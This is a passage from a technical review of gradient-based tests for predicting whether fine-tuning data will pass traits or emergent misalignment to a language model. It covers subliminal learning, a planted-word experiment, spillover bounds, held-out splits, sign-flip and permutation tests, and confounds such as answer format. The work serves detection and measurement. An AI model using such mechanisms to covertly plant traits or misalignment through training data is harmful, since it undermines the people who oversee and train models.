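2. Pick any input. Let $J$ be the *Jacobian*, a matrix of slopes that gives the change in the model's outputs for a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs have changed by approximately $Jd$.
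3. The student's error is therefore $-Jd$, and its training gradient is $g = J^\top(-Jd) = -J^\top J d$.
4. A plain gradient step moves the student by $s = -\eta g = \eta J^\top J d$. Its inner product with the teacher's move is

$$s \cdot d = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher took a plain gradient step on some loss, $d$ points against the gradient of that loss, and the student's step lowers the same loss to first order, even if the student sees no data related to that loss.

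For example, suppose an output rises by 1 per unit of the first parameter and by 3 per unit of the second, and the teacher has moved by (0.2, −0.1). The teacher's output has changed by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. To imitate that change, the student moves in the direction (−0.1, −0.3). Its first parameter moves in the direction opposite to the teacher's, but the inner product of the two moves is still positive. It is −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01, the square of the change in the teacher's output.

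The proof depends on the shared starting point. If the student starts from a different point, its error includes all the other differences between the two models, and its Jacobian is different too, so the expression is no longer a square and can have either sign. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. A gradient test should therefore use gradients from the model that will be trained. Gradients from a smaller or more convenient model might give such data a score near zero, which would be correct for that model but wrong for the one we care about.

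Shared initialisation is enough for the one-step result, but it isn't always necessary for a trait to transfer. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trained small student networks on MNIST digits to imitate extra teacher outputs that weren't used to classify digits. Students that shared the teacher's initialisation reached 75% accuracy on digits, compared with 9.5% for students that didn't. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, randomised one part of the student at a time. When the hidden layers differed from the teacher's, transfer still worked if there were enough extra outputs. When the final classification layer differed, accuracy stayed at chance. Over a long run, the student can learn to reproduce the teacher's internal representation from scratch, but it needs a compatible final layer to classify digits from that representation.

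The small-step assumption is more of a problem for fine-tuning. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees the direction of only the student's first step, and that a teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal but can be harder to follow over many steps. In the owl experiment, the teacher was prompted rather than trained, so its parameters hadn't moved. This makes $d$ zero, and the theorem doesn't directly apply.

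Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how students acquire traits from prompted teachers. They found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that students learn a similar vector. They also measured the gradient with respect to the activations, and found that a step on the teacher's numbers pushes the activations slightly further along this vector than a step on ordinary numbers. Yet students trained with plain gradient descent did not acquire the trait, even when their training loss fell about as far as with Adam. A few LoRA parameters had such large gradients that they dominated the plain updates, while Adam's rescaling allowed the weaker signal to have an effect. They mention concurrent work in which plain gradient descent did transmit traits after tuning, but they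 couldn't reproduce it. On their evidence, a positive overlap at the start was too weak to produce the behaviour under plain gradient descent, the kind of step for which the theorem holds.

### Following the overlap through a whole run

Li and colleagues extend the theory to many steps by splitting the student's change into a part that always has the right sign, a part caused by drifting gradients, and a part caused by the teacher's other training examples. They argue that the last two behave like noise and average out over a long run, but they assume this rather than prove it.

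Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the alignment directly. Their network had 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three spare. They trained the teacher on MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same initialisation to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, without any digit images or labels. At each step, they computed the gradient of the imitation loss on the current batch of noise and the gradient of the digit-classification loss on 10,000 real images held out from the teacher's training, both at the student's current parameters. They measured accuracy on the separate MNIST test set.

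Across 100 random seeds, students averaged 55.3% accuracy, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, and the mean cosine was only 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 parameters, so the cosine between two random directions would average zero and typically be about 0.002 in size. The alignment was therefore tiny but persistent, and it was stronger early in training, when the digit loss fell fastest.

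A correlation like this doesn't show that the alignment causes the learning, so Kitkana and Arora removed it. Writing $g$ for the imitation gradient and $b$ for the digit gradient, they replaced $g$ whenever $g \cdot b$ was positive with

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}\, b$$

which is the part of $g$ at right angles to $b$. Accuracy dropped to 10.1%, about what guessing gives, while the students learned to imitate the spare outputs just as well as before. Geometry explains why imitation hardly suffered. Removing the component multiplies the first-order fall in the imitation loss by $1 - \cos^2$, and at a cosine of 0.0075 that is a reduction of less than 0.01%.

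This is much better evidence of causation than an overlap score, because the data and the training procedure stayed the same and only one component of the gradient changed. The experiment probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the intervention removed the component when it favoured digit classification but kept it when it opposed digit classification, which happened on about a fifth of steps in the ordinary runs. The altered updates were therefore biased against learning digits, and the digit loss rose markedly. Removing the component on every step, whatever its sign, would be a cleaner test. Kitkana and Arora also trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient after the projection, so the final update may not be exactly orthogonal to $b$.

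They also tested *liminal training*, a mitigation that earlier work had found effective in small language models. It adds a penalty for moving the student's outputs away from the original model's. The penalty was at full strength for the first of five passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. The penalty reduced the alignment during the first pass but did not remove the push toward digit classification, and learning sped up again as the penalty faded. Students still reached 49.0% accuracy, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. A mitigation that looks successful at an early checkpoint may therefore only have delayed the behaviour.

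The size of an overlap at one checkpoint can be misleading. In the experiment, a cosine of 0.0075 was enough to raise the students' accuracy from chance to 55% because it kept the same sign over most of roughly 300 steps. Nadaf's cosines at the first step were two to four times larger, in a far bigger model, but nearly all the movement they could predict had happened by step 20.

### When does fine-tuning have to change other behaviour?

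The imitation theorem covers only data that a related model wrote. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a result that doesn't depend on where the data came from. They define *spillover* as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on another set of inputs, and ask when fine-tuning on a few examples makes it unavoidable.

The gradient of a squared loss is a linear combination of the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. These output gradients span the *fine-tuning tangent space*, the set of directions in which the data can initially move the parameters. The *tangent-space overlap*, $\gamma$, is the smallest root-mean-square change in the outputs on the other inputs that a unit step in this space can produce. If $\gamma$ is above zero, moving the model in any of these directions changes its outputs elsewhere.

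The lower bound comes from two facts. Let $\lVert r_0 \rVert$ be the size of the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, and let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the most that a unit move can change its outputs on them. To correct the errors, the parameters must move at least $\lVert r_0 \rVert / \sigma_{\max}$. And every unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least $\gamma$. Combining the two gives

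$$\text{spillover} \;\geq\; c \left( \frac{\gamma\, \lVert r_0 \rVert}{\sigma_{\max}} \right)^2$$

where $c$ is a constant, equal to ½ for a linear model. Suppose there is one fine-tuning example with an error of 1, and its output has slopes (2, 0). Gradient descent corrects the error by moving the first parameter by 0.5. If the output on the other inputs has slopes (1, 5), it changes by 0.5 as well, for a spillover of 0.125. If its slopes are (0, 5), it doesn't change.

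For nonlinear models, most of the proof consists of showing that the slopes stay nearly constant. This requires the initial errors to be small enough that training ends close to where it began, which is called the *lazy regime*. The slopes at the starting model are then a good basis for forecasting the whole run. Spillover can still occur, because even a short move in an overlapping direction changes the other outputs.

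Awasthi and colleagues tested this on linear regression and on a small network with one attention layer. Spillover rose with overlap, and penalising parameter movement made the parameters move less but didn't eliminate the spillover. In another experiment, spillover increased as the other inputs moved further from the fine-tuning examples, which they take as evidence against explanations based on similarity between inputs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for the linear model, because they moved the inputs further away by making them larger, and a linear model's outputs change more on larger inputs whatever the reason for the change.

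This theorem is hard to apply to emergent misalignment. It assumes squared loss, while language models train on cross-entropy. It also requires the number of fine-tuning examples to be small, because $\gamma$ is a minimum over all the directions the data spans, and each new example adds directions in which the overlap might be close to zero. Finally, it requires far fewer outputs than parameters, and for a language model every possible next token counts as an output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 6,000 answers of 200 tokens each have 120 billion outputs, more than the number of parameters in either of the models that Reddy and colleagues used, so the theorem can't apply directly to the insecure-code dataset. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs testing on real language models.

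Spillover also has no direction, because squaring the change in the outputs discards its sign. The bound can therefore guarantee that a model's answers to medical questions will change without showing whether they become more or less harmful. A gradient inner product has a sign, but it provides no such guarantee beyond a small step.

The change in Mistral's AUC from 0.431 to 0.865 doesn't necessarily show that real fine-tuning leaves the lazy regime, because a training gradient combines the slopes of the outputs with the model's errors. Fine-tuning reduces the errors on the examples it fits, so it can change their gradients a lot even if the slopes barely move.

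### Choosing checkpoints

Gradients from any single checkpoint may be misleading, because networks often learn in stages. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as the model passes from one stage to the next. They confirmed this in a toy model, and found that influence between tokens in language models also changes around known stages of development. It isn't clear how much of this happens in a short fine-tuning run, where the model has already passed through most of those stages.

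Studies of image generators give conflicting advice about which checkpoint is best. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) found that the final checkpoint gave the most accurate scores, judged by how well they predicted the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) recommends checkpoints from the period when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients fluctuate early on and contain little information near convergence. It also found that some images had unusually long gradients at one checkpoint, which made them look influential for many unrelated test images. Scaling the gradients to a common length reduced this problem.

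For a forecast, the starting model is the natural choice, with a short warm-up if a new LoRA adapter needs one. The warm-up is better done on an equal mixture of candidate and control data, because warming up on the candidate data alone would recreate the difference between seen and unseen examples that complicates the insecure-code result. If the goal is to explain a completed run, checkpoints should start within the first few dozen steps. Nadaf's runs lasted one pass through the data, so saving a checkpoint after each pass would have missed the period when the first gradient was useful. If only the fine-tuned model is available, a high score is a good reason to look more closely at the data, but it is weak evidence about what the data did.

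## Which prompts and data must be held out, and how is significance judged?

The choice of target, score, layers or checkpoint can change the sign of a gradient test's result. Suppose the candidate data has no effect on the behaviour, and someone tries four scores on five groups of layers. If the twenty results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. In practice the results are correlated, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The usual remedy is to build the target and make these choices on one set of prompts, then run the test on held-out prompts.

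### How a split can leak

The simplest mistake is to tune the test on the prompts that later serve as evidence. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. For example, someone running a gradient test might drop the prompts with low scores and report the mean of the rest. Some of the dropped prompts scored low by chance, so the mean rises whether or not the data has any effect. The choice of prompts can also change the measured behaviour a lot, as it did with Betley and colleagues' two sets of questions.

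Choosing how to judge the answers is also a form of tuning. Domingues and colleagues note that misalignment results are sensitive to the judge and the scoring threshold, so it is best to fix both in advance. Reddy and colleagues avoided one source of leakage by choosing their four layers on maths problems unrelated to the harmful answers they later used as a target.

Splitting the prompts at random can put near-duplicates on both sides. The question list that Paulo and colleagues used has two questions about scuba diving without training, two from people who want money quickly, and four about a child who may have swallowed something harmful. If one scuba question helps build the target and the other tests it, the second is barely a new test. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, describes the same mistake with medical images, where pictures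 of one patient end up in both the training and test sets. It also describes studies of premature birth that duplicated cases before splitting the data, which made the test set artificially similar to the training set. The equivalent here would be to have a language model write five versions of each of eight prompts and then split the forty at random.

Training examples can also share wording or subject matter with the target prompts. One of Paulo and colleagues' questions comes from a software developer whose manager wants to put them on a performance plan, and one of the training datasets consists of bad career advice. A high inner product between the two might reflect only the shared subject. If a model trained on that dataset answered the question badly, this wouldn't count as emergent misalignment under Domingues and colleagues' definition, which covers only prompts outside the fine-tuning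 domain.

Leaks like these are common in other fields. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews of errors in 329 papers across 17 fields and found leakage in every field.

### Splitting by block

The way to avoid most of these leaks is to split *blocks* instead of single prompts. A block is a group of prompts or training examples that share a topic, template or source. The procedure is:

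1. Group the prompts into blocks, and group the training examples in the same way. Remove training examples that closely match a target prompt, or at least report the result with and without them.
2. Use some of the blocks to choose the target loss, score, layers, checkpoint, compression and judge.
3. Freeze these settings, and write down what result would count as a failure.
4. For each remaining block of prompts, compute the target gradient and its inner product with the candidate data's mean training gradient. Subtract the same quantity for the control dataset.
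5. Measure the behaviour on those remaining blocks too, after a small step or a full fine-tuning run.
6. Rotate the blocks, so that each one is held out once.

Any quantity estimated from prompts belongs in step 2. For example, subtracting the average gradient of *all* the prompts from each prompt's gradient would let the held-out prompts influence the target. It would also force the adjusted scores to average zero, so some blocks would have negative scores however strong the effect was.

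The rotation in step 6 is called *cross-fitting*. It uses every prompt as evidence but never tests settings on prompts that were used to choose them. The results are not quite independent, because with eight blocks and one held out at a time, any two rounds share six of the seven blocks used to choose the settings. If an exact p-value matters, it is cleaner to choose the settings on separate prompts and keep all eight blocks for the test.

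It helps to have someone else write the held-out prompts, or at least to write them separately. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, which looks for misalignment in a model's activations, tested its directions on prompts written independently of the 115 used to find them. Small prompt sets can also mislead. In the same paper, one direction transferred well between two models on fewer prompts but failed on the full set of 115.

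Freezing the settings sometimes means discounting a result that looks positive. Nautiyal decided in advance that a confidence interval wider than 0.15 would count as inconclusive. One run gave an AUC of 0.624 with an interval entirely above 0.5, but the interval was 0.152 wide, so Nautiyal did not count it as a success. A fresh set of answers from the same checkpoint gave an AUC of 0.526, which supported that decision.

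After the main test, one can repeat it on layers that weren't used to choose the score. If the score was tuned on the last four layers, the same formula can be applied unchanged to the earlier ones. A difference that appears there too is less likely to be an accident of selection. If no difference appears, the result is harder to interpret, because Vitel and Chhabra found that early, middle and late layers can rank the same examples quite differently. The layers also process the same texts, so agreement among twenty layers is weaker evidence than twenty independent replications.

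### Forty prompts in eight blocks

Suppose we have 40 held-out prompts in eight blocks of five. Each prompt has a score, which is its inner product with the candidate data's gradient minus its inner product with the control's. If scores within a block have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the variance of their overall mean is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$$

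where $m$ is the number of prompts per block. The 40 prompts are therefore worth about 40 / 3, or 13, independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the blocks is too small by a factor of about 1.7.

Treating related questions as independent can make a real evaluation look much more precise than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times as large, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

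Miller's adjustment works well with hundreds of blocks but is unreliable with eight. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, report a rule of thumb that fewer than forty blocks is a small number, and recommend a *sign-flip test*, which can work with as few as five. For our example it goes as follows:

1. Average the scores within each block, which leaves eight numbers.
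2. Compute the mean of the eight.
3. Recompute the mean for every way of giving the eight numbers plus or minus signs. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways, including the original.
4. The one-sided p-value is the fraction of these means that are at least as large as the original.

If all eight block means are positive, changing any sign lowers the overall mean, so only the original arrangement reaches the observed value and p = 1/256, or about 0.004. If all 40 prompt scores were positive, treating the prompts as independent would instead give p = 1/$2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion.

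The sizes matter when the signs are mixed. Suppose the eight block means have sizes 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

| Block means that are negative | Sum of the eight | Sign patterns at least as large | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1 of 256 | 0.004 |
| One of size 1 | 16 | 3 of 256 | 0.012 |
| The one of size 4 | 10 | 26 of 256 | 0.10 |

With $q$ blocks, the test's smallest possible p-value is $1/2^q$, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five blocks. A two-sided test needs six, because reversing every sign gives a mean of the same size. With more than about ten blocks, Cai and colleagues suggest sampling the sign patterns at random and always including the original.

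One of the two main assumptions is that the blocks are approximately independent. If the scuba block and the electricity block both consist of people asking whether something dangerous is safe, their scores may rise and fall together, and it would be better to merge them. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) studies such merging, and also requires that no block be negligible in size. But merging leaves fewer blocks, and with only four, the p-value can't be below 1/16.

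The other assumption is symmetry. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain that the test is exact if, when there is no effect, each block's result is as likely to be any given amount above zero as the same amount below. An average of zero isn't enough. For example, if a block mean is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, it averages zero, but all eight blocks will be positive 43% of the time, and the test will then give a p-value of 1/256. Averages over large blocks tend to be more symmetric, but five prompts are too few to rely on this, so it is worth plotting the individual scores to look for a few large negative ones.

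### Permuting the labels of the training data

The sign-flip test treats the training data as fixed, which makes it easier to pass than it seems. Suppose we split the *control* dataset randomly in half and call one half the candidate data. The mean gradients of the halves will differ slightly by chance. The target gradients of our eight blocks probably have a lot in common, such as the tone of a harmful answer. If this common part is large enough, its inner product with the chance difference will give all eight block means the same sign. About half the time that sign is positive and p = 1/256. The test has then correctly found that one half favours the behaviour more than the other, but the difference comes from the random split and not from the kind of data in each half.

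A *permutation test* checks whether the difference between the candidate and control examples could be an accident of which examples each dataset happened to contain. We pool the examples, shuffle the candidate and control labels, and recompute the difference many times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be such an accident. For the dot product, this takes little computation, because we can reuse each training example's inner product with the mean target gradient instead of computing more gradients. With 999 random shuffles plus the original arrangement, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

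If the training examples are related, their labels should be shuffled by block. Many of the career questions that Paulo and colleagues print follow one pattern, in which a person in one job wants to move to another and asks about courses or projects. Thousands of such examples may carry much less information than thousands of independent ones. With four candidate blocks and four control blocks, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 1/70. If each request comes with both an insecure and a secure answer, swapping labels within pairs is better because it keeps the requests identical in both groups.

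Permuting labels tests whether the two datasets could have come from the same distribution, so any systematic difference can lead to rejection, including a difference in length or format. Ritzwoller and colleagues also note that a permutation test for a difference in means can be unreliable even in large samples if the groups differ in other ways, such as their spread. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error before permuting usually fixes this.

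The two tests cover different sources of error, so a claim about a kind of data and a kind of behaviour should pass both.

### Why millions of numbers are not millions of observations

The inner product adds up one term per parameter, but all the terms come from the same texts, so they don't amount to a large independent sample. Replacing a single training example can change every term, and a larger model would add terms without adding new evidence about the data.

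Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) examined one issue of a leading neuroscience journal, found the mistake in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%.

Pairs of examples have the same problem. Suppose the score for training example $i$ and prompt block $j$ is an overall mean plus a part that depends on $i$, a part that depends on $j$, and a part particular to the pair. If these parts are independent with variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$, the variance of the average over $N$ examples and $M$ blocks is

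$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{NM}$$

With 6,000 training examples, eight blocks of prompts and all three variances equal to 1, the standard error is 0.35. Treating the 48,000 pairs as independent would give 0.008, about 45 times too small. Adding more training examples would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only eight blocks.

The insecure-code AUCs of Reddy and colleagues have this structure, because all 12,000 code examples share one small set of harmful answers as their target. Reddy and colleagues reported no intervals, and our earlier standard error of about 0.005 reflects only sampling of the code examples. Replacing the fine-tuned Qwen model's harmful answers with Mistral's changed the Qwen model's AUC by about seventy times that standard error. This change overstates the error from sampling the target, because the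 new answers came from a different model. Recomputing the AUC with each question's answers left out in turn would give a fairer estimate.

### Targets built from half the questions

Paulo and colleagues used the same 44 questions to build their target gradient and to measure misalignment after retraining. To check whether this overlap mattered, they also built targets from 22 and 36 of the questions. They ranked the training examples with each target, divided each ranking into ten equal bins, fine-tuned a separate model on each bin, and measured misalignment on all 44 questions. The relationship between bin and misalignment was very similar for all three targets.

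This is decent evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on including every evaluation question in the target. If the target built from 22 questions had worked only on those questions, the models trained on different bins would have behaved alike on the other 22, and the differences averaged over all 44 would have shrunk by about half. Paulo and colleagues saw no such change. The 36-question target is less informative, because the differences would have shrunk by only 18%, which noise could hide.

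Half of the evidence still comes from questions that helped build the target. The near-duplicates weaken the check further because a random half-and-half split has about an even chance of separating each similar pair. A strict split would keep related questions together in blocks and measure misalignment only on blocks that weren't used to build the target. If Paulo and colleagues kept the models' answers to each question, they could do most of this without new training.

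Their second check is closer to a strict split. They sorted the questions into three types, "persona and worldview", "everyday interpersonal advice" and "safety and harm", then built a target from each type and measured misalignment on each type separately. Rankings from one type still predicted misalignment on the others, though slightly less well than on the same type. The near-duplicates mentioned above all fall within a single type, so they can't explain the transfer between types. A ranking that merely fitted particular questions about scuba diving or swallowed batteries would be unlikely to predict what a model says about ruling the world.

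Three types are too few for a convincing sign-flip test, whose smallest p-value would be 1/8. A strict version would also choose the score, checkpoint and compression using one type before looking at the others, and would use a different judge for the final measurement. If the judge marks down blunt answers, training examples that teach bluntness will rank high, and models trained on them will look more misaligned on every question, including the held-out ones. The judge's close agreement with GPT-4.1-mini is reassuring only if GPT-4.1-mini doesn't also mark down blunt answers.

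### Training seeds and sampled answers

Measuring the behaviour itself adds two sources of error. A model can give different answers to the same question, and two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce different models.

Misaligned models' answers vary a lot. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* scored a Qwen model's answers for harmlessness before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. When asked for its one wish, the original model always scored 100. The fine-tuned model averaged 78, with a standard deviation of 32. With that spread, the standard error of the mean is about 10 points for ten answers and about 3 for a hundred.

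More answers help only up to a point. With $n$ independent questions and $K$ answers to each, Miller divides the variance of the average score into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{variance between answers}}{K}\right)$$

In Miller's example, each answer is right or wrong and the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the variance by 60%, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than 67%. Any further reduction requires more questions. Repeated answers to the same question also aren't independent, so a bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, should resample whole questions. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluations, does this.

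Asking more questions or sampling more answers will not reduce the variation between training runs. Nautiyal ran the same procedure with three random seeds, and the planted word appeared in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. With 20 independent prompts, the standard error of a rate near 40% is 11 percentage points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 100% and 40%. Someone who trained only one model could have reported any of these rates, with an error bar that did not include the variation between runs.

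Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for each filtered dataset, combining four initialisations with three orderings of the data. If the misalignment rate varied between independent runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the mean of twelve runs would have a standard error of about 3 points. But the twelve runs share four initialisations, so if initialisation caused most of the variation, the standard error would be closer to 5 points.

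Gradient scores also depend on the seed. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different seeds of the same model. If each score is a shared part plus independent noise, and the correlation is 0.8, averaging over four seeds raises the shared part from 80% to 94% of the variance. Averaging is worth doing before deciding which individual examples to remove.

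The comparison with the control dataset works best when both models are tested on the same prompts and, where possible, trained with the same seeds and data order. Some prompts draw harmful answers more easily whatever the training data, and taking the difference on each prompt removes much of this variation. Miller calculates that a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance of their difference by a third in a simple case. A separate sign-flip test can then be run on the differences between paired runs. If five candidate models, trained with five different seeds, all show more of the behaviour on the held-out blocks than their matched controls, the one-sided p-value is 1/32.

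## What else can make gradients overlap?

Even when a significance test rules out chance, the difference can come from a feature of the data other than the suspected property. Suppose the candidate data is harmful advice in bulleted lists, the control data is sound advice in prose, and the target answers are also lists. The candidate data will probably have the larger inner product, and a small step on it may well lower the target loss more, but some or all of the difference may come from the list format. A *confound* is a feature like this, which occurs together with the suspected property and can produce overlap without it.

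### A direction common to all gradients

Training on almost any set of conversations probably teaches a model some of the same things, such as when to stop and how an assistant usually sounds. Gradients from unrelated datasets can therefore have a large part in common. Suppose every gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and a separate part of length 1, which is orthogonal to the shared part and to every other gradient's separate part. The dot product of two such gradients is 3 × 3 = 9 and each has length $\sqrt{9+1}$, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9, even though nothing specific links them. Averaging the gradients over each dataset would bring the cosine closer to 1, because the separate parts shrink and the shared part doesn't.

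Subtracting the mean gradient of control data removes the shared part and leaves cosines near zero. For the dot product, this is the same as subtracting the control dataset's score:

$$(g_{\text{cand}} - g_{\text{ctrl}}) \cdot b = g_{\text{cand}} \cdot b - g_{\text{ctrl}} \cdot b$$

It is safer to subtract the gradients first and then take the inner product than to subtract one cosine from another. If the control examples are more varied, with an unrelated part of length 2 instead of 1, their cosine with the target is $9/\sqrt{13 \times 10}$, or 0.79. The candidate examples still have a cosine of 0.9, which gives them an apparent lead of 0.11 that has no link to the behaviour.

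Real gradients seem to have many shared directions. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose long worked solutions for training a model on a particular kind of problem. They subtracted the mean gradient from five pools of candidate maths solutions and computed the *principal components*, the directions along which the remaining gradients vary most. The top 50 components accounted for 87–89% of the remaining variance. They then ranked the candidates against five targets and tried to identify the target from the ranking alone. They succeeded 56% of the time when the rankings used only those 50 directions and 71% when the rankings used all the other directions, compared with 20% for guessing.

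The benefit for training was small. Training on 3,000 solutions selected by the direction of their raw gradients gave an average score of 44.9% on four maths competitions. The average was 45.3% after subtracting the mean and 45.9% after also removing the 50 components, compared with 41.4% for random selection. The standard error from sampling answers was about one point per competition, so the one-point gain over raw gradients is only slightly larger than its own standard error, and the model was trained only once on each selection.

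For a behaviour test, removing principal components is riskier than subtracting the mean. If half the pool is insecure code, the difference between insecure and secure code might be a leading component, and removing it would delete the signal. Estimating the components from control data alone reduces this risk. Even then, the filtered score describes an update that training never makes, because the optimiser uses the original gradients. The filtered score can help explain a difference in the raw scores, but it shouldn't replace them.

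### Answer format

Format and content usually go together. Tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple choice, for example, so a gradient that reflects multiple choice is hard to tell apart from one that reflects knowledge. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two by putting the same questions into different formats:

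1. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science, and predicting the output of a program.
2. They converted each benchmark to seven answer formats, which gave 35 datasets. Two formats were binary (True/False and Yes/No), four used option labels (A–D, a–d, W–Z and 1–4), and one was JSON, a notation for structured data.
3. They computed gradients of the loss on the answers to 64 questions per dataset. They left out the parameters that represent individual tokens, so that shared vocabulary couldn't produce overlap there.
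4. For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples.

The average cosine is low whenever single examples are noisy, so they corrected for noise. Write $\hat c(A,B)$ for the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ for the average cosine between different examples within $A$. The corrected value is

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

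If examples have an average cosine of 0.25 within each dataset and 0.1 between datasets, the corrected cosine is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. This estimates how closely the datasets' underlying directions align, assuming noise is independent across examples.

| What the two datasets share | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Kind of answer format, but not the benchmark | near 0.4 |
| Benchmark, but not the kind of format | near 0 |
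| Neither | −0.001 on average |

The gradient of a maths question with a lettered answer resembled that of a trivia question with a lettered answer, but not that of the same maths question with a True/False answer. The comparison within a kind of format includes pairs that share no answer labels, such as A–D and 1–4.

The result held in eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, from four families. It also held throughout pretraining. Kim and colleagues tested ten checkpoints of OLMo, taken between 1 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, and ten of Pythia. The order was the same after each later stage of OLMo's training, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

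They then looked for the same pattern in the data that LESS had selected in its original experiments. For each of three target benchmarks, LESS selected the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, and each selection over-represented its target's answer format. In the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, lettered answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. Step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA, a question-answering benchmark. The pattern was stable across the three released seeds.

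The first ratio reflects a small change in the data, since lettered answers went from 0.9% of the pool to about 3% of the selection. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to roughly 14% of the selection, and were mostly replaced by short ones. At least for MMLU, the skew could be due to answer length as much as to multiple choice. The labels are also approximate, since the rules that assigned them agreed with a manual check on 27 of 30 examples.

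The inner product may still have predicted the change in loss correctly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on examples in the target's format often improves benchmark scores. But their experiment gives reason to doubt that overlapping gradients indicate a shared skill, and the same doubt applies to inferring shared harmfulness from overlap.

The effect may be smaller for harmful advice. Most of the answers Kim and colleagues used were a single word or label, which leaves little room for content, whereas advice can run to hundreds of tokens. However, He and colleagues found that bulleted lists ranked highly as a threat to safety, which suggests that format still matters in longer answers.

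To measure how much it matters in a particular case, one can rewrite both the candidate and the control data in two formats and score all four versions. Suppose the mean inner products are:

| | Lists | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 5 | 2 |
| Sound advice | 4 | 1 |

Comparing harmful lists with sound prose gives a difference of 4, but only 1 comes from harmfulness and the other 3 from format. If the effect of harmfulness had differed between the columns, format and content would be interacting, and a single number for either would be misleading. A language model asked to turn bad advice into prose may soften it, so the rewriting needs care.

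### Topic, wording and language

Shared phrasing also raises gradient scores. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched a pretraining corpus for the texts behind a model's factual answers. Their prompts followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and many of the top results largely imitated the template. They reduced this by estimating the curvature matrix partly from the prompts' gradients, which gives less weight to directions that all the prompts share. In a search of Wikipedia sentences, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first text that states the fact) rose from 0.295 to 0.365.

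Target prompts for a behaviour often share a template too. If they all begin "I'm thinking about" and end with a request for advice, data with the same pattern can score highly whether the advice is good or bad. Using several templates, and topics that the candidate data doesn't cover, makes this less likely.

Training data that shares a topic with the target behaviour can have a real effect on the model, but not the effect we want to test for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that support particular facts, to check which data each fact depended on. They then ranked training sentences by influence for a model trained on Wikipedia. Of the top ten sentences, 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. A sentence about Paris can make "Paris" a more likely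 answer to any question about cities without teaching the model what the capital of France is.

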